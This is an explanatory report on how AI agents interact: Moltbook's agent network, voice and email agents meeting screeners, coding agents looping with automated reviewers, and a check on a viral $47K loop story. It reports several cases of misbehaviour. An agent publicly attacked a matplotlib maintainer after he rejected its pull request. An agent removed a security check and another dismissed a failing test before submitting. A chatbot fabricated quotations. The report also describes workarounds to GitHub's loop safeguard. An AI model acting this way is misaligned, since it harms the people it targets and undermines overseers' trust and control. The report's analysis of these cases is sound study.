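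Other evidence suggests that irregular timing is a poor sign that a person runs an account. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the timing of posts and comments from the 100 busiest accounts still active in March, and found it irregular in 99 of them. Most of these accounts were far too fast to be human, with one showing a median gap of 0.012 seconds between posts or comments. They worked in bursts separated by long pauses. Lewis argues that regular posting around the clock can prove an account is automated, but that irregular posting is not proof of a human. An agent's timing may be irregular because it is retrying after an error or because its owner has closed the laptop.

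Li checked the method mainly against Moltbook's shutdown. When the site came back, every agent's owner had to log it in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were operating the irregular accounts. It suggests that those accounts had attentive owners, but an owner who quickly logs an agent back in doesn't necessarily write its posts. Li also attributes a later rise in regular accounts to timer-driven agents needing no manual reconfiguration, which contradicts the statement that every agent had to be logged in again.

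Speed is more reliable than rhythm for showing that software sent a message. Lewis found from the timestamps that an agent called eudaemon_0 posted two comments of more than 700 characters less than a millisecond apart, which is faster than anyone can type. A person could still have told the agent what to write about.

Most owners probably do something between writing their agent's posts and leaving it alone. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, surveyed 53 owners of agents whose posts stood out from others'. Fifty had changed their agent's setup, and about two-thirds made changes at least weekly. One owner they interviewed noticed that his agent, which wrote about affordable food, was always responding to the same things, so he widened its subject to finance. Even if the agent then wrote all its finance posts automatically, he had chosen the subject.

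### Did the agents form a society?

Some researchers assumed that Moltbook's agents-only rule was followed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as the largest public society of agents to date, with no human users taking part. The posts that made Moltbook famous seemed to support this assumption, with agents discussing their own consciousness, announcing a crab-themed religion called Crustafarianism and writing manifestos against humanity.

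Li traced six such themes to the first account that posted each one. Three of these accounts had irregular timing, one was classified as unclear, and two could not be classified. None of the four classified accounts was clearly autonomous, which Li treats as strong evidence of human involvement. But only 15.3% of all classified accounts were autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 51%).

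The themes' decline after the shutdown is somewhat better evidence. Anti-human content fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, and Li attributes the drop to the loss of human prompting. But about three-quarters of the accounts that looked autonomous in the first days also never posted again, so timer-driven agents leaving could explain part of the drop. Many agents also wrote fondly about "my human", a phrase that came from Moltbook's own instructions.

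Ideas sometimes passed between agents. Lewis follows one that seems to have started with the customs of a Muslim household in Singapore. The household's assistant, AI-Noon, described *isnad*, the chain of narrators that scholars use to judge whether a saying of the Prophet is authentic. Within a day, another agent, eudaemon_0, had adopted AI-Noon's religious vocabulary, and it later applied *isnad* to checking where an agent's software came from. A third agent then applied the idea to its own memory files and credited eudaemon_0.

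In the exchange, eudaemon_0 also warned about agreement among agents, writing that if every narrator in a chain is the same scholar, a longer chain adds no corroboration. That warning would have been useful to the agents in the AI Village during their search for the contact list.

Most agents on Moltbook wrote about a narrower range of subjects over time. Lai and colleagues followed agents' posts from January to June and used embeddings to measure how far apart each agent's posts were within a week. Unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart. Posts by the same Reddit user averaged 0.79 apart, and posts by the same agent averaged 0.49. The average distance between an agent's posts fell by about 0.013 a week during its first four weeks, while Reddit users' averages didn't fall. The evidence that agents grew more like each other was much weaker, and only 45% of those observed for at least four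 weeks did so.

De Marzo and colleagues found that some of Moltbook's overall patterns resemble those of human sites. For example, a few posts attract most of the comments, and interest in a post fades at a similar rate. But such patterns can arise without relationships between agents. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied thousands of agents that used a public wiki in June 2026 to help each other pass a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. Simple models in which agents copied what they saw reproduced most of the group's structure, including how agents gathered on certain pages and formed their names.

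Moltbook was hardly a society. Its agents read each other's writing and occasionally borrowed ideas, but they seldom replied back to the same agent, and much of what they did followed a checklist. For example, Moltbook's reference material encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but the checklist omitted that step for weeks, and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes.

### Moltbook after its sale

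Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed price and hired the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, into its AI lab, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. Meta seems to have been more interested in identifying agents than in hosting their conversations. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes a Meta executive who praised Moltbook's registry, which ties agents to their human owners. Existing users could keep using the site "temporarily".

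The platform was still running in October, but with fewer than a tenth as many active agents as at its peak. De Marzo and colleagues put that peak at about 124,000 active agents a week, soon after the launch. The remaining agents still produced roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few dozen new agents joined each day.

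## What happens when an AI that calls or emails reaches an AI that screens?

Moltbook's agents could simply ignore a post, but on a phone call everything one side says prompts the other to respond, so two voice agents are more like Ann's and Ben's mail programs. Companies now sell outreach agents, which sell, recruit, book appointments and chase refunds, and gatekeeper agents, which answer phones, screen unknown callers and sort mail. There is little public evidence of the two kinds meeting, and in most of the reported cases a person was on one end.

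### Who calls and who answers

The Ukrainian article *Muse Can Now Call US Companies* (Sizov, 2026) reports that Meta's personal agent Muse, launched in September 2026, had more than 10 million users by October. In November, Meta let it phone US businesses such as cable companies and restaurants that don't take online bookings. The feature requires a paid subscription, which starts at $20 a month. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) compares Muse with its rivals. Google's Gemini makes similar calls from the user's own number. Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, can also call individuals who have agreed to be called, and Google is exploring calls to friends and family.

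OpenAI's Dots, launched on 29 September, are more likely to encounter a screening AI through written messages. *Introducing dots* describes them as always-on agents, and the Japanese version adds that each has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. They can also schedule meetings, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

In South Korea, a calling agent named Pickle reached 400,000 users in 40 days (Edaily, *From Restaurant Calls to KTX Tickets*, 2026). It opened one call to a Seoul restaurant by introducing itself as an AI assistant and asking for a table for three (Park, *"This Is an AI Assistant"*, 2026).

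In July, Zoom opened its AI receptionist, which answers calls, to businesses on any phone provider (Hale, 2026, *Zoom will let you add a fully AI receptionist at work*). Some employers also use voice agents. The software company Fireflies says its agents have run 40,000 calls in 97 countries, including job screening (Stan, 2026, *Fireflies launches Voice Agents for screening, sales and support calls*).

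Apple added Call Screening to the iPhone in 2025. Before its release, TechRadar's *I get annoying spam calls all the time* reported a projection that it could stop more than a billion spam calls a year. But iGeeksBlog's *How to Use Call Screening on iPhone in iOS 26* points out that the feature is off by default, so the number of iPhones that have it doesn't show how many people use it.

None of these figures measures calls between two AIs. Internal posts described by Stanciuc (2026) in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* also show that human contractors placed some of the calls attributed to Muse.

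### What people have reported

The best evidence comes from companies' statements to the trade press about customer service. The Korean article *Are You an AI, Customer?* (An, 2026) reports that South Korea's three mobile carriers and the internet company Naver now restrict service calls from AI agents because they can't check whether the account holder authorised the agent. Some agents also repeated the same question or kept asking unnecessary ones, which held up other customers. Staff still answer agents' general enquiries, but if a request needs an identity check, they phone the account holder. The agents' calls were answered by people rather than by an AI, and the companies didn't say how many there were.

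Pickle's chief executive admitted on 4 December that the company had communicated too little with such platforms, according to Edaily's *Pickle CEO Admits Lack of Contact With Platforms* (2026). The Korean government plans to expand a consultative body that brings the two sides together.

In hiring, the evidence is anonymous forum posts. Kim (2026), in *Something That Wasn't Human Phoned Our Company*, retells a recruiter's account of a call from an applicant's AI assistant, which asked whether an interview could be rescheduled. The recruiter said yes, and the assistant said it would tell the applicant and ended the call. Another commenter asked, for privacy reasons, that the person concerned call in. The agent asked what it could find out without personal information, then kept repeating its questions.

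For health insurance, the accounts come from companies that sell calling agents. Infinitus, whose agents phone US insurers to check patients' benefits, says some insurers refuse AI calls because badly built agents prolong calls and clog the lines. Infinitus has an interest in saying this because it presents its own agents as better. Gatlin, writing for the rival company SuperDial, also advertises agents that get information without overwhelming call centres. Neither company provides call counts or recordings.

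Independent reporting shows AI on both sides of insurance disputes. *AI vs. AI* (Vollers, 2025) describes patients and doctors using it to fight denied claims while insurers use it too. But the two sides can exchange appeals and decisions without a phone call or a loop.

The closest thing to a report of two AIs on a call is Lee (2026), *"Are You Human?" Restaurant Staff Ask*, from 5 December. Its headline refers to "machines' chatter" in call centres. The article opens with a Seoul skin clinic where a staff member noticed a caller's odd accent and asked whether the caller was Korean or foreign. A phrase in a headline can't establish how often machines talk to each other, let alone how often they get stuck.

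Salesforce expects personal agents to add to call-centre traffic, but Rijo (2026), in *Salesforce says personal AI agents will add call center traffic*, found no survey, sample or call volume to support that prediction.

### Identification and turn-taking

The iPhone's screener asks unknown callers for their name and reason for calling. Once it has both, the phone rings and the owner can answer or ignore the call (Apple, 2025). The exchange is short because the screener asks set questions and then stops, even if an outreach agent answers badly or mistakes the screener for the owner.

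A receptionist that can hold a conversation is riskier. Suppose a patient's agent may share a date of birth only after confirming that it has reached the right clinic, and the clinic's agent may confirm details only after receiving a date of birth. If the clinic's agent treats even its own name as a protected detail, each agent can keep asking the other to go first, even though both are following sensible privacy rules. The commenter in Kim's article was in a similar position, but a person would eventually give up.

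Agents that speak can also misjudge when to talk. In a press release published by LiveNews.co.nz, *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (2026), the calling-software company AI Rudder gives the example of a restaurant host who says "mm-hmm" to agree. The caller's agent takes this as an interruption and stops mid-sentence. When the host then says "Tuesday at… let me check," the agent cuts in to accept a time she never gave. That example involves a person. If two such agents spoke at once, both might stop, wait one second and start again together. Giving each a random delay would normally fix that.

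### Holding and redialling

Call centres depend on some people hanging up when they have waited too long. Suppose an insurer's line receives 30 calls an hour and its staff can handle 25. With human callers, the queue grows until about five an hour give up. If every caller is an agent that never hangs up, the queue grows by five an hour, to 40 calls by the end of an eight-hour day. Gemini can already wait on hold, and iDrop News' *Phone App Now has Call Screening and Hold Assist* describes an iPhone feature that does the same for the phone's owner.

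Two agents can also put each other on hold. For example, a shop's agent says it will check the stock, and the customer's agent uses the pause to ask the customer about colours. If each agent then waits for the other to speak first, the line stays silent until one side's time limit runs out.

From 1 January 2027, a new rule in California will require businesses there to try to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The rule will limit some waits, but not the number of calls. The callback may reach the customer's screener or voicemail, and the customer's agent may then call the business again.

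Rijo raises the related problem of agents that redial every few hours, and asks who would pay for them. An agent that calls every three hours about one unanswered question makes 56 calls a week.

### When voicemail answers

A voice agent that reaches voicemail may mistake the greeting for a person and begin its pitch. The recording limit ends that call, but the recipient's agent can then read the transcript, call back, reach the first agent's voicemail and leave a message there.

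The loop gain of this phone tag is

chance that a call reaches voicemail × further calls that each voicemail causes

If 80% of calls reach voicemail and each voicemail leads to an average of 0.9 further calls, the gain is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the expected total, including the first call, is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.72), or about 3.6. If the caller also retries while the recipient's agent calls back, each voicemail causes two calls. The gain is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the number of calls grows until something limits it.

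Asking a person before each call would break this loop. AI Rudder says users of its CALL-E service approve the exact plan every time. Each retry needs its own approval too, because an agent with permission to "keep trying until they answer" can keep exchanging calls with the screening agent without asking again.

### Follow-ups to an automatic answer

Sales software often sends a fixed series of emails and stops when the recipient replies, on the assumption that the person is interested or wants to be left alone. An automatic reply may arrive when neither is true.

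Suppose a software company's sales agent writes to Marta, who buys equipment for a hospital. Her assistant, also an agent, handles her sales mail and replies, "Thanks, this may be relevant. Could you send more detail on pricing?" The sales agent records a promising lead, drops its five-email series and starts an open-ended conversation. It sends the prices and asks about the hospital's needs, and the assistant answers with a question about delivery. The two agents exchange forty messages without Marta hearing of the product.

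The five-email limit worked until the first reply turned it off. Email's Auto-Submitted label won't help either if the assistant's harness sends replies without it. The assistant could end the thread by saying that Marta will reply only if she is interested, and then sending nothing more. The sales company could keep counting its messages towards the original limit until a person on either side takes over. That limit would also protect Marta from an agent that keeps answering emails it has already dealt with, as one did in the OpenClaw study.

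### Meetings that never settle

Two personal agents can exchange many messages to arrange one dinner. Suppose they take turns proposing a time when their own user is free, and each proposal has a 25% chance of suiting the other user. They need four proposals on average. If one user is free only in the mornings and the other only after work, no proposal will work, but the agents can keep offering new dates for months. Because each message offers a new date, a repetition check would miss the problem.

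If one agent sent all its user's free times at once, the other could accept one or reply that none worked. Many people would rather not show a stranger's agent that much of their calendar. Limiting the agents to three or four proposals before they ask their users reveals less of it.

The agents may keep changing a meeting time after they agree on it. Suppose Tom's agent moves a shared call from noon to three to protect his lunch, and Aisha's moves it back to noon because she collects her children at three. This is the same reversal loop as Mathbot and FrescoBot's. If each agent checks the calendar every 30 minutes and their checks alternate, they could move the call 96 times a day. Tom and Aisha might notice the repeated notifications, unless their agents sort those too.

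### Why both logs can show a success

Each company usually has a record of what its own agent was trying to do and what it heard, but not of the other agent's instructions or what happened afterwards. For example, Hiya, which sells caller identification and spam protection, says in *Apple's iOS26 Call Screening* that an exchange with the iPhone's screener may count as an "answer" even if the owner never picks up. Hiya also advises callers to check that their voice AI can handle the screening prompt.

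Suppose a sales team makes 1,000 calls. A person picks up 150 of them, and in another 350 the screener takes a name and a reason for calling, but no person picks up. Counting both as answered gives a logged answer rate of 50% instead of 15%. If the software calls back everyone who answered without buying, it will call those 350 numbers again.

Other failures can look just as good from both ends. The entries below are hypothetical, apart from the first row's "answered", which comes from Hiya's warning:

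| What happened | Caller's log | Gatekeeper's log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The owner ignored a screened call | Answered | Unknown caller screened |
| The receptionist promised a callback that reached voicemail | Request delivered | Call handled without staff |
| Two agents exchanged 40 emails that no person read | Engaged lead | Sales mail handled |
| Two agents agreed on a time and later moved it back and forth | Meeting booked | Meeting booked |

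The phone's owner may not know that a call took place. *PSA*, a user's bug report on Apple's developer forum, describes screened calls that left no missed-call notice or badge in iOS 26.0 and a test version of 26.1. Apple may have fixed this since.

Failures may also be too scattered to notice. Suppose 5% of Muse's 10 million users pay for it and make two business calls a month, an AI answers 10% of those calls, and one in 1,000 of these gets stuck. That would come to 100 stuck calls a month, and because they would be spread over businesses across the country, they could easily go unreported. All four rates are guesses.

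PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) reports that users are legally responsible for the calls Grok Bot makes, so they have some reason to check those calls. Gemini shows a live transcript and lets the user take over, so a user who is watching should catch some loops. But most people presumably delegate a call so that they don't have to listen to it.

### Data that would show the rate

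To measure the rate of runaway calls, someone would need to know which calls had an AI on both ends. For each one, the record should include the number of turns, the length, who ended it, whether the task was done and how many further calls it caused. Companies could then report

runaway rate = AI-to-AI exchanges that passed a set limit without progress ÷ all AI-to-AI exchanges

The limit should cover the whole errand, because ten two-minute calls about one refund may each look normal.

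Phone companies are well placed to find phone tag because their records show which numbers called each other, when and for how long. Without listening to any calls, they could look for pairs of numbers that trade short calls every few hours, although people also call each other in this pattern. An email provider that hosts both mailboxes could look for long threads in which software sent every message. Infinitus also sells agents to insurers, so if two of its agents are ever on the same call, it could compare both sides of the conversation.

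A random sample would be more useful than a collection of complaints, and it need not be huge. If researchers checked 3,000 AI-to-AI calls and found no runaway among them, they could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, since

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The sample would have to include nights and weekends, when the other side is most likely to be a machine.

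## What happens when coding agents meet automated reviewers?

Records of calls between voice agents are private, but coding agents and automated reviewers do much of their work in public on GitHub, where anyone can read their exchanges and count the rounds.

A repository holds a project's code and its history. To change the code, a contributor opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can discuss before a maintainer merges them into the project. An automated reviewer is a program that reads the proposed changes and comments on them. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs when something happens in the repository, for example to test every new change.

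### From comment to change and back

Suppose a coding agent opens a pull request with code that calculates delivery dates for an online shop. An automated reviewer comments that the code ignores public holidays. That comment triggers the agent, which adds a list of holidays and pushes (uploads) the new version. The push triggers the reviewer, which comments that the list covers only one country. The agent adds more countries, and the reviewer requests tests. Each comment is reasonable, but neither program has a rule for when the code is good enough.

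Ordinary product settings can create a loop in which an automated reviewer comments on each code change and a coding agent responds with another change. Anthropic's Code Review can run once per pull request, on request or after every push. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, warns that if Devin responds to all bots, the cycle of comments and code changes "can repeat indefinitely". Devin therefore ignores comments from bots by default, although a company can allow it to respond to some or all bots.

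That default has an exception for lint failures, which are errors found by an automatic check for style problems and simple mistakes. Devin always responds to these, so it could presumably still loop if its fixes kept failing the check. Devin also ignores its own reviewer's "No Issues Found" comments, so a clean review ends the exchange.

A loop between a coding agent and an automated reviewer can be expensive. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives an average price of $15–25 per review. A loop that ran one round every half hour would produce 48 reviews a day and cost $720–1,200, plus the cost of the coding agent. Administrators can set a monthly cap.

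### Loops on the public record

In August 2026, a user reported that Claude Code had replied to a real review comment, then treated its own reply as a new comment and replied to that too. This happened four times in one session, across two pull requests, according to the guide *Claude Code Keeps Replying to Its Own PR Comments?* by Mercer, a pen name used by staff at Aident, a company that sells tools for agents. The guide doesn't cover how the session ended.

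Account names don't distinguish Claude Code's comments from its user's, because both come from the same account. Claude Code's automated replies end with a fixed line that identifies them, like email's Auto-Submitted label, but the program watching for comments evidently didn't filter them out. Mercer worked around this by instructing the model to ignore any comment that ends with that line. The model still has to run to apply the rule, so every false alarm uses a turn.

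Other reports are less detailed. Bondarchuk writes in *I Let Agents Write My Code* that he came back from making coffee to find that his review program had sent OpenAI's Codex the same feedback four times in a row. In *Agent is battling until eternity with the 'code reviewer'*, a user of the app builder Replit complains that its agent and built-in reviewer kept adding unnecessary features to a simple app until the user stopped them. Another user ended similar exchanges by asking for only the critical recommendations and rejecting the rest.

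At the software company CleverThis, agents left more than 20 redundant status comments on one pull request. CleverThis' *chore(agents): reduce redundant CI status reporting across agents* proposes new instructions to prevent this. The same bot account that wrote the proposal also reviewed it and demanded changes, including the addition of a missing milestone and label. CleverThis' *chore(agents): improve ca-continuous-pr-reviewer* gives the reviewing agent a rule to skip code it has already reviewed. This prevents duplicate reviews, but it wouldn't end a loop in which the coding agent pushes a new version after each review.

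### What the large studies measured

GitHub says Copilot, its AI assistant, has completed more than 60 million code reviews and that more than one in five reviews on the site now involve an agent. Much of the research on agent-written code uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined the 33,596 AIDev pull requests in repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. Of these, 61% had no review. Among those with a review, 59% had only AI reviewers and 10% had only human ones. People wrote 28% of the review comments, but more than a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix something.

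Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found an AI review on 8.8% of 2.8 million agent-written pull requests. The share calculated from Duma and colleagues' much narrower sample is 35%. Popular projects may be more likely to install automated reviewers, which could explain some of the gap. Some of it may also arise because Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could count only agents that left a recognisable signature.

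The study also found that pull requests written by one AI product and reviewed by another rose from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 in the third. The first AI review typically arrived within five minutes, so a loop could go through several rounds before a person looked at it. Copilot mostly reviewed its own pull requests, which raises the same concern about shared blind spots as Anthropic's shopkeeper and its manager.

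The number of rounds is harder to establish. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code. Of those started by an AI reviewer, 85–87% ended after the first comment. But a coding agent may respond with a new version of the code instead of a reply, and the reviewer may then start a new conversation about the new lines. A loop of ten rounds could therefore appear in these figures as ten one-comment conversations.

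Only 928 of the conversations (0.3%) had an AI reviewing an AI's code, and in 94% of those, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. The count of 928 is probably too low, because Zhong and colleagues identified authors by their accounts, and code that an agent submitted from its user's account would count as human-written.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) provides better evidence that long loops were rare. Most of the merged Claude Code pull requests it studied contained only the original submission, so they involved no loop. However, the study predates the widespread use of automated review.

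Acceptance rates vary widely. In the same study, projects accepted 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of those written by people. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives average rates of 83% for Codex and 45% for Copilot. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) reports that maintainers merged 45% of pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on, compared with 68% of those with only human reviewers. People may not bother to review changes that look unpromising, so this difference doesn't show that automated review leads to rejection.

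Coding agents could also create a slower loop by fixing their own merged code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests had a verified follow-up fix within 30 days, and the same agent wrote about 70% of those fixes. If each fix needed another fix at the same rate, the loop gain would be 0.045. Even with the study's looser count of 22.9%, each merged change would lead to an average of about 0.3 later fixes in total.

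### GitHub's safeguard and how agents get around it

Workflows could loop long before coding agents existed, because a workflow can push code, which can start another workflow. GitHub limits this through the token it gives each workflow run. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* explains that actions taken with this token normally don't start new workflows. The exceptions are two kinds of event meant for starting workflows deliberately, and pull requests that a workflow opens or updates. Runs started by these pull requests wait for a person with write access to approve them.

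Like email's blank return address, this rule works without GitHub having to interpret what the workflow wrote. But it covers only that token. If an agent uses a personal access token or a GitHub App token, its pushes and comments can start workflows automatically. GitHub recommends these tokens to developers who want one workflow to start another, and reminds them that accidental recursion costs money.

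Agent companies have also added filters. According to a reply in *Automations*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, Cursor ignores comments from bots partly to avoid chained triggers. The same reply describes a workaround in which a helper workflow reposts a trigger comment from a real user's account, but this also removes the protection against loops.

GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent* (2025) that the agent would respond only when someone with write access mentioned it. A year later, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. Copilot can now write code and review it without human involvement, but by default a person has to pass the review back to the agent, which is enough to prevent a loop.

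Other changes make it easier to remove people from the process. By default, workflows don't run on Copilot's changes until someone approves them, but GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that removes this requirement. GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026) describes automations that start when a comment contains chosen text. An automation whose own comment contains that text might trigger itself again unless another filter stops it.

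The documented limits mostly cover a single run. Anthropic offers an optional turn limit for Claude Code's GitHub workflows, and GitHub ends a stuck Copilot session after an hour. Like the framework limits discussed earlier, these limits reset when a new comment triggers a new run. Closing the pull request is a more reliable way to stop the exchange, because Copilot doesn't respond to mentions in closed pull requests.

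### When repeated review helps

Repeated attempts can improve code when each one gives the agent new information. A compiler, for example, reports errors regardless of how confident the agent is. In *LLMLOOP* (2026), GPT-4o mini received compiler errors and then test results. The largest improvement came from getting the code to compile, and the example tests supplied with each problem also helped a lot. Later stages, including tests the model wrote itself, added less.

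Vague requests to improve the code work much worse. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) found that a model that had not reached a correct solution within three or four attempts was unlikely to find one later. But the code kept growing, to more than 40 times its original length with Claude and 34 times with GPT-OSS-20B.

Automated review falls between these two cases, since a reviewer may find a real fault or just ask for something more. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) tested a chain of three agents on programming tasks, one to write the code, one to review it and one to make the changes. The average score did not change significantly. In one task, the reviewer pointed out two problems, and fixing them raised the score from 22 of 23 tests to all 23.

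In another case, Claude Opus had correctly fixed how a browser read colours, and the reviewer asked only for more tests. Claude Sonnet added them, but also rewrote the rounding and broke a test that had been passing. This outside check had worked, but Sonnet wrongly decided that the failure was unrelated and submitted the code.

Detailed reviews made this kind of overreach worse. Sonnet changed 46 lines on average when it received the full comments and 19 when it received summaries. The worst failures disappeared when Sonnet was allowed to skip any problem it wasn't confident about, which suggests that an agent should be able to decline a review comment.

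### Converging and endless loops

Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* describes a loop that reached its limit before the work was finished. The coding agent had to make users confirm any change to their email address. It built the confirmation step but left in place an older route that changed the address immediately. The security reviewer reported this as the only blocking problem. The agent's first fix broke other features, and after three rounds the old route was still open and there were 37 findings, seven of them blocking.

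The reviewers identified the same fault but requested different fixes. One called for rejecting requests that contained an email address, another for removing the address, and a third for ignoring it. The agent received all three as equal instructions.

In Contrast Security's *Too Many Cooks*, conflicting reviews led an agent to reverse its own work. The agent had written a function that deleted database records without requiring a login. The security reviewers objected, so it added a login check. The product reviewer then objected that the specification hadn't asked for one, and the agent removed it, which let anyone on the network delete the records. Another round of review would presumably have brought back the security complaint. That would make this a reversal loop like the Wikipedia bots', except that only one program was making the edits.

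Contrast sells security software, and these are two selected runs from its own tests. It says that most of its runs converged.

A simple model shows what separates the two outcomes. If fixing each finding creates *g* new ones on average, and the reviewer also raises *c* fresh points every round, then

findings next round = *g* × findings this round + *c*

Here *g* is the loop gain. Starting from ten findings, three combinations give these averages:

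| Round | *g* = 0.3, *c* = 0 | *g* = 0.3, *c* = 2 | *g* = 1.2, *c* = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.9 | 51.6 |

The first loop converges and the third gets steadily worse. The second can look as if it is converging because most of the findings disappear quickly, but the average never falls below about 2.9. A reviewer could plausibly raise an issue every time. Imbue's reviewer raised issues with 8 of 15 solutions that had already passed every test, and 6 of those 8 were about missing tests.

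*Adversarial Review* (2026) sets a strict stopping rule. A reviewer must find no flaws on its first pass, and a second agent must agree immediately. Any available tests must then pass before the agent commits the code. This loop could run for a long time if the reviewer keeps raising minor points. Counting only blocking problems would avoid much of this.

People also limit the feedback between coding agents and automated reviewers by ignoring many of the reviewers' suggestions. In Zhong and colleagues' data, projects adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers'. An agent instructed to address every comment doesn't limit the feedback this way.

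Contrast recommends calling in a person if the number of blocking findings hasn't fallen since the previous round. This is a sensible rule, but the count can overstate or understate the problems. In the second round of the email task, four reviewers reported the same open route, so duplicates may account for some of the increase. In the other task, the agent resolved the product reviewer's complaint by removing the login check, which made the software less safe. A test that tried to delete a record without logging in would have caught that.

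A round limit is still necessary, but reaching it shouldn't count as approval. *Autonomous PR Review Loop* describes one developer's system, which allows three rounds by default. The system labels the pull request "done" if no comments still need action. If it reaches the limit, it labels the pull request "escalated" and asks a person to decide.

### The matplotlib dispute

Human reviewers can also get into conflicts with coding agents. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The submission was for a task labelled as a good first issue for newcomers. PC Gamer reports that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the task was open only to human contributors.

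The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published about Shambaugh. The post accused him of gatekeeping and claimed he had closed the request because he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", according to 404 Media. Willison (2026) concluded that the agent was running on OpenClaw and could act with considerable autonomy. 404 Media was more sceptical about such agents in general, pointing to human activity behind supposedly independent posts on Moltbook. The blog post alone can't show whether a person told the agent to write it.

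This escalation involved only one agent and a person. A routine rejection led to a public personal attack, which none of the safeguards against workflow loops would have prevented. Shambaugh could close the pull request, but he could not control what the agent published on another site.

Ars Technica then covered the dispute in an article that contained invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses that the reporters had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it made them up because his blog blocks AI agents from reading it. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations and withdrew the article.

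## Which widely shared reports survive a check?

Shambaugh could show that the quotations in Ars Technica were invented because he knew what he had said. Most stories about runaway agents have no such witness. The most often repeated one is about two agents that talked to each other for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

### The eleven-day loop

The story goes back to a 2025 Medium post by the engineer Teja Kusireddy. Rapidflow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* gives the post's title as *We Spent $47,000 Running AI Agents in Production*. Goryachev, who writes about how agents hand work to each other, says the news site TechStartups covered it on 14 November 2025.

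The fullest summary is ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems*. The company GetOnStack used four agents to help people research market data. Agent A sent Agent B a request for help, B replied with a request for clarification, and neither could break the cycle. The weekly bill for using the models rose from $127 to $891, then $6,240, then $18,400.

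GetOnStack later built a platform for running agents safely, with spending limits and loop limits, and the post offered 50 teams a place in a private beta. ZenML warns its readers about this commercial interest, which gave the company an incentive to overstate the loss but doesn't make the story false. None of the retellings includes an invoice, a log or an account from a second witness, or names the model the agents used.

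### What the retellers added

In *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, Anhaia calls the $47K figure "real", though the only support is the Medium post and the TechStartups article. Anhaia notes that the Medium post mentions only "four LangChain agents", and that their roles of research, analysis, verification and summary come from TechStartups.

Okodi uses similar roles in *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working* and acknowledges that they are illustrative. Okodi also reconstructed the exchange between the agents "based on how these architectures typically fail". The verification agent asks for more detail, the analysis agent adds some, and the additions raise new questions. Rapidflow Automation presents much the same exchange as fact, except that the analysis agent starts it.

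Anhaia's version describes a different exchange, in which the verifier keeps asking the analyser to "please clarify section 3.2" in effectively the same words. A check for exact repeats would catch Anhaia's loop on the second round but miss Okodi's entirely, so an engineer could easily choose a detector because of a detail that nobody observed.

Other retellings change the story more. In *Your Agent Loops Forever* (2026), the victim is "someone on Reddit" with a single agent that keeps calling tools. Pixelfield's British version describes an experiment that cost about £40,000, in which the team finds the loop on day 11 but still gets a bill for week four. PulseAugur's *AI agents cost $47K in runaway loop; observability failed* calls the incident recent and says the team had logging and monitoring, whereas ZenML says the team had no real-time cost monitoring and no way to trace conversations.

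Several of these writers also have something to promote. Okodi is building a monitoring product, Anhaia recommends a guide to agents, and Rapidflow Automation is an agency that builds them. Hall's *How to stop an AI agent from burning $47,000 in a loop* presents Faramesh, a spending-cap tool that Hall works on. Their advice about limits is mostly sound, but their articles add no evidence that the loop happened.

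### The bills don't add up

The four weekly bills come to

$127 + $891 + $6,240 + $18,400 = $25,658,

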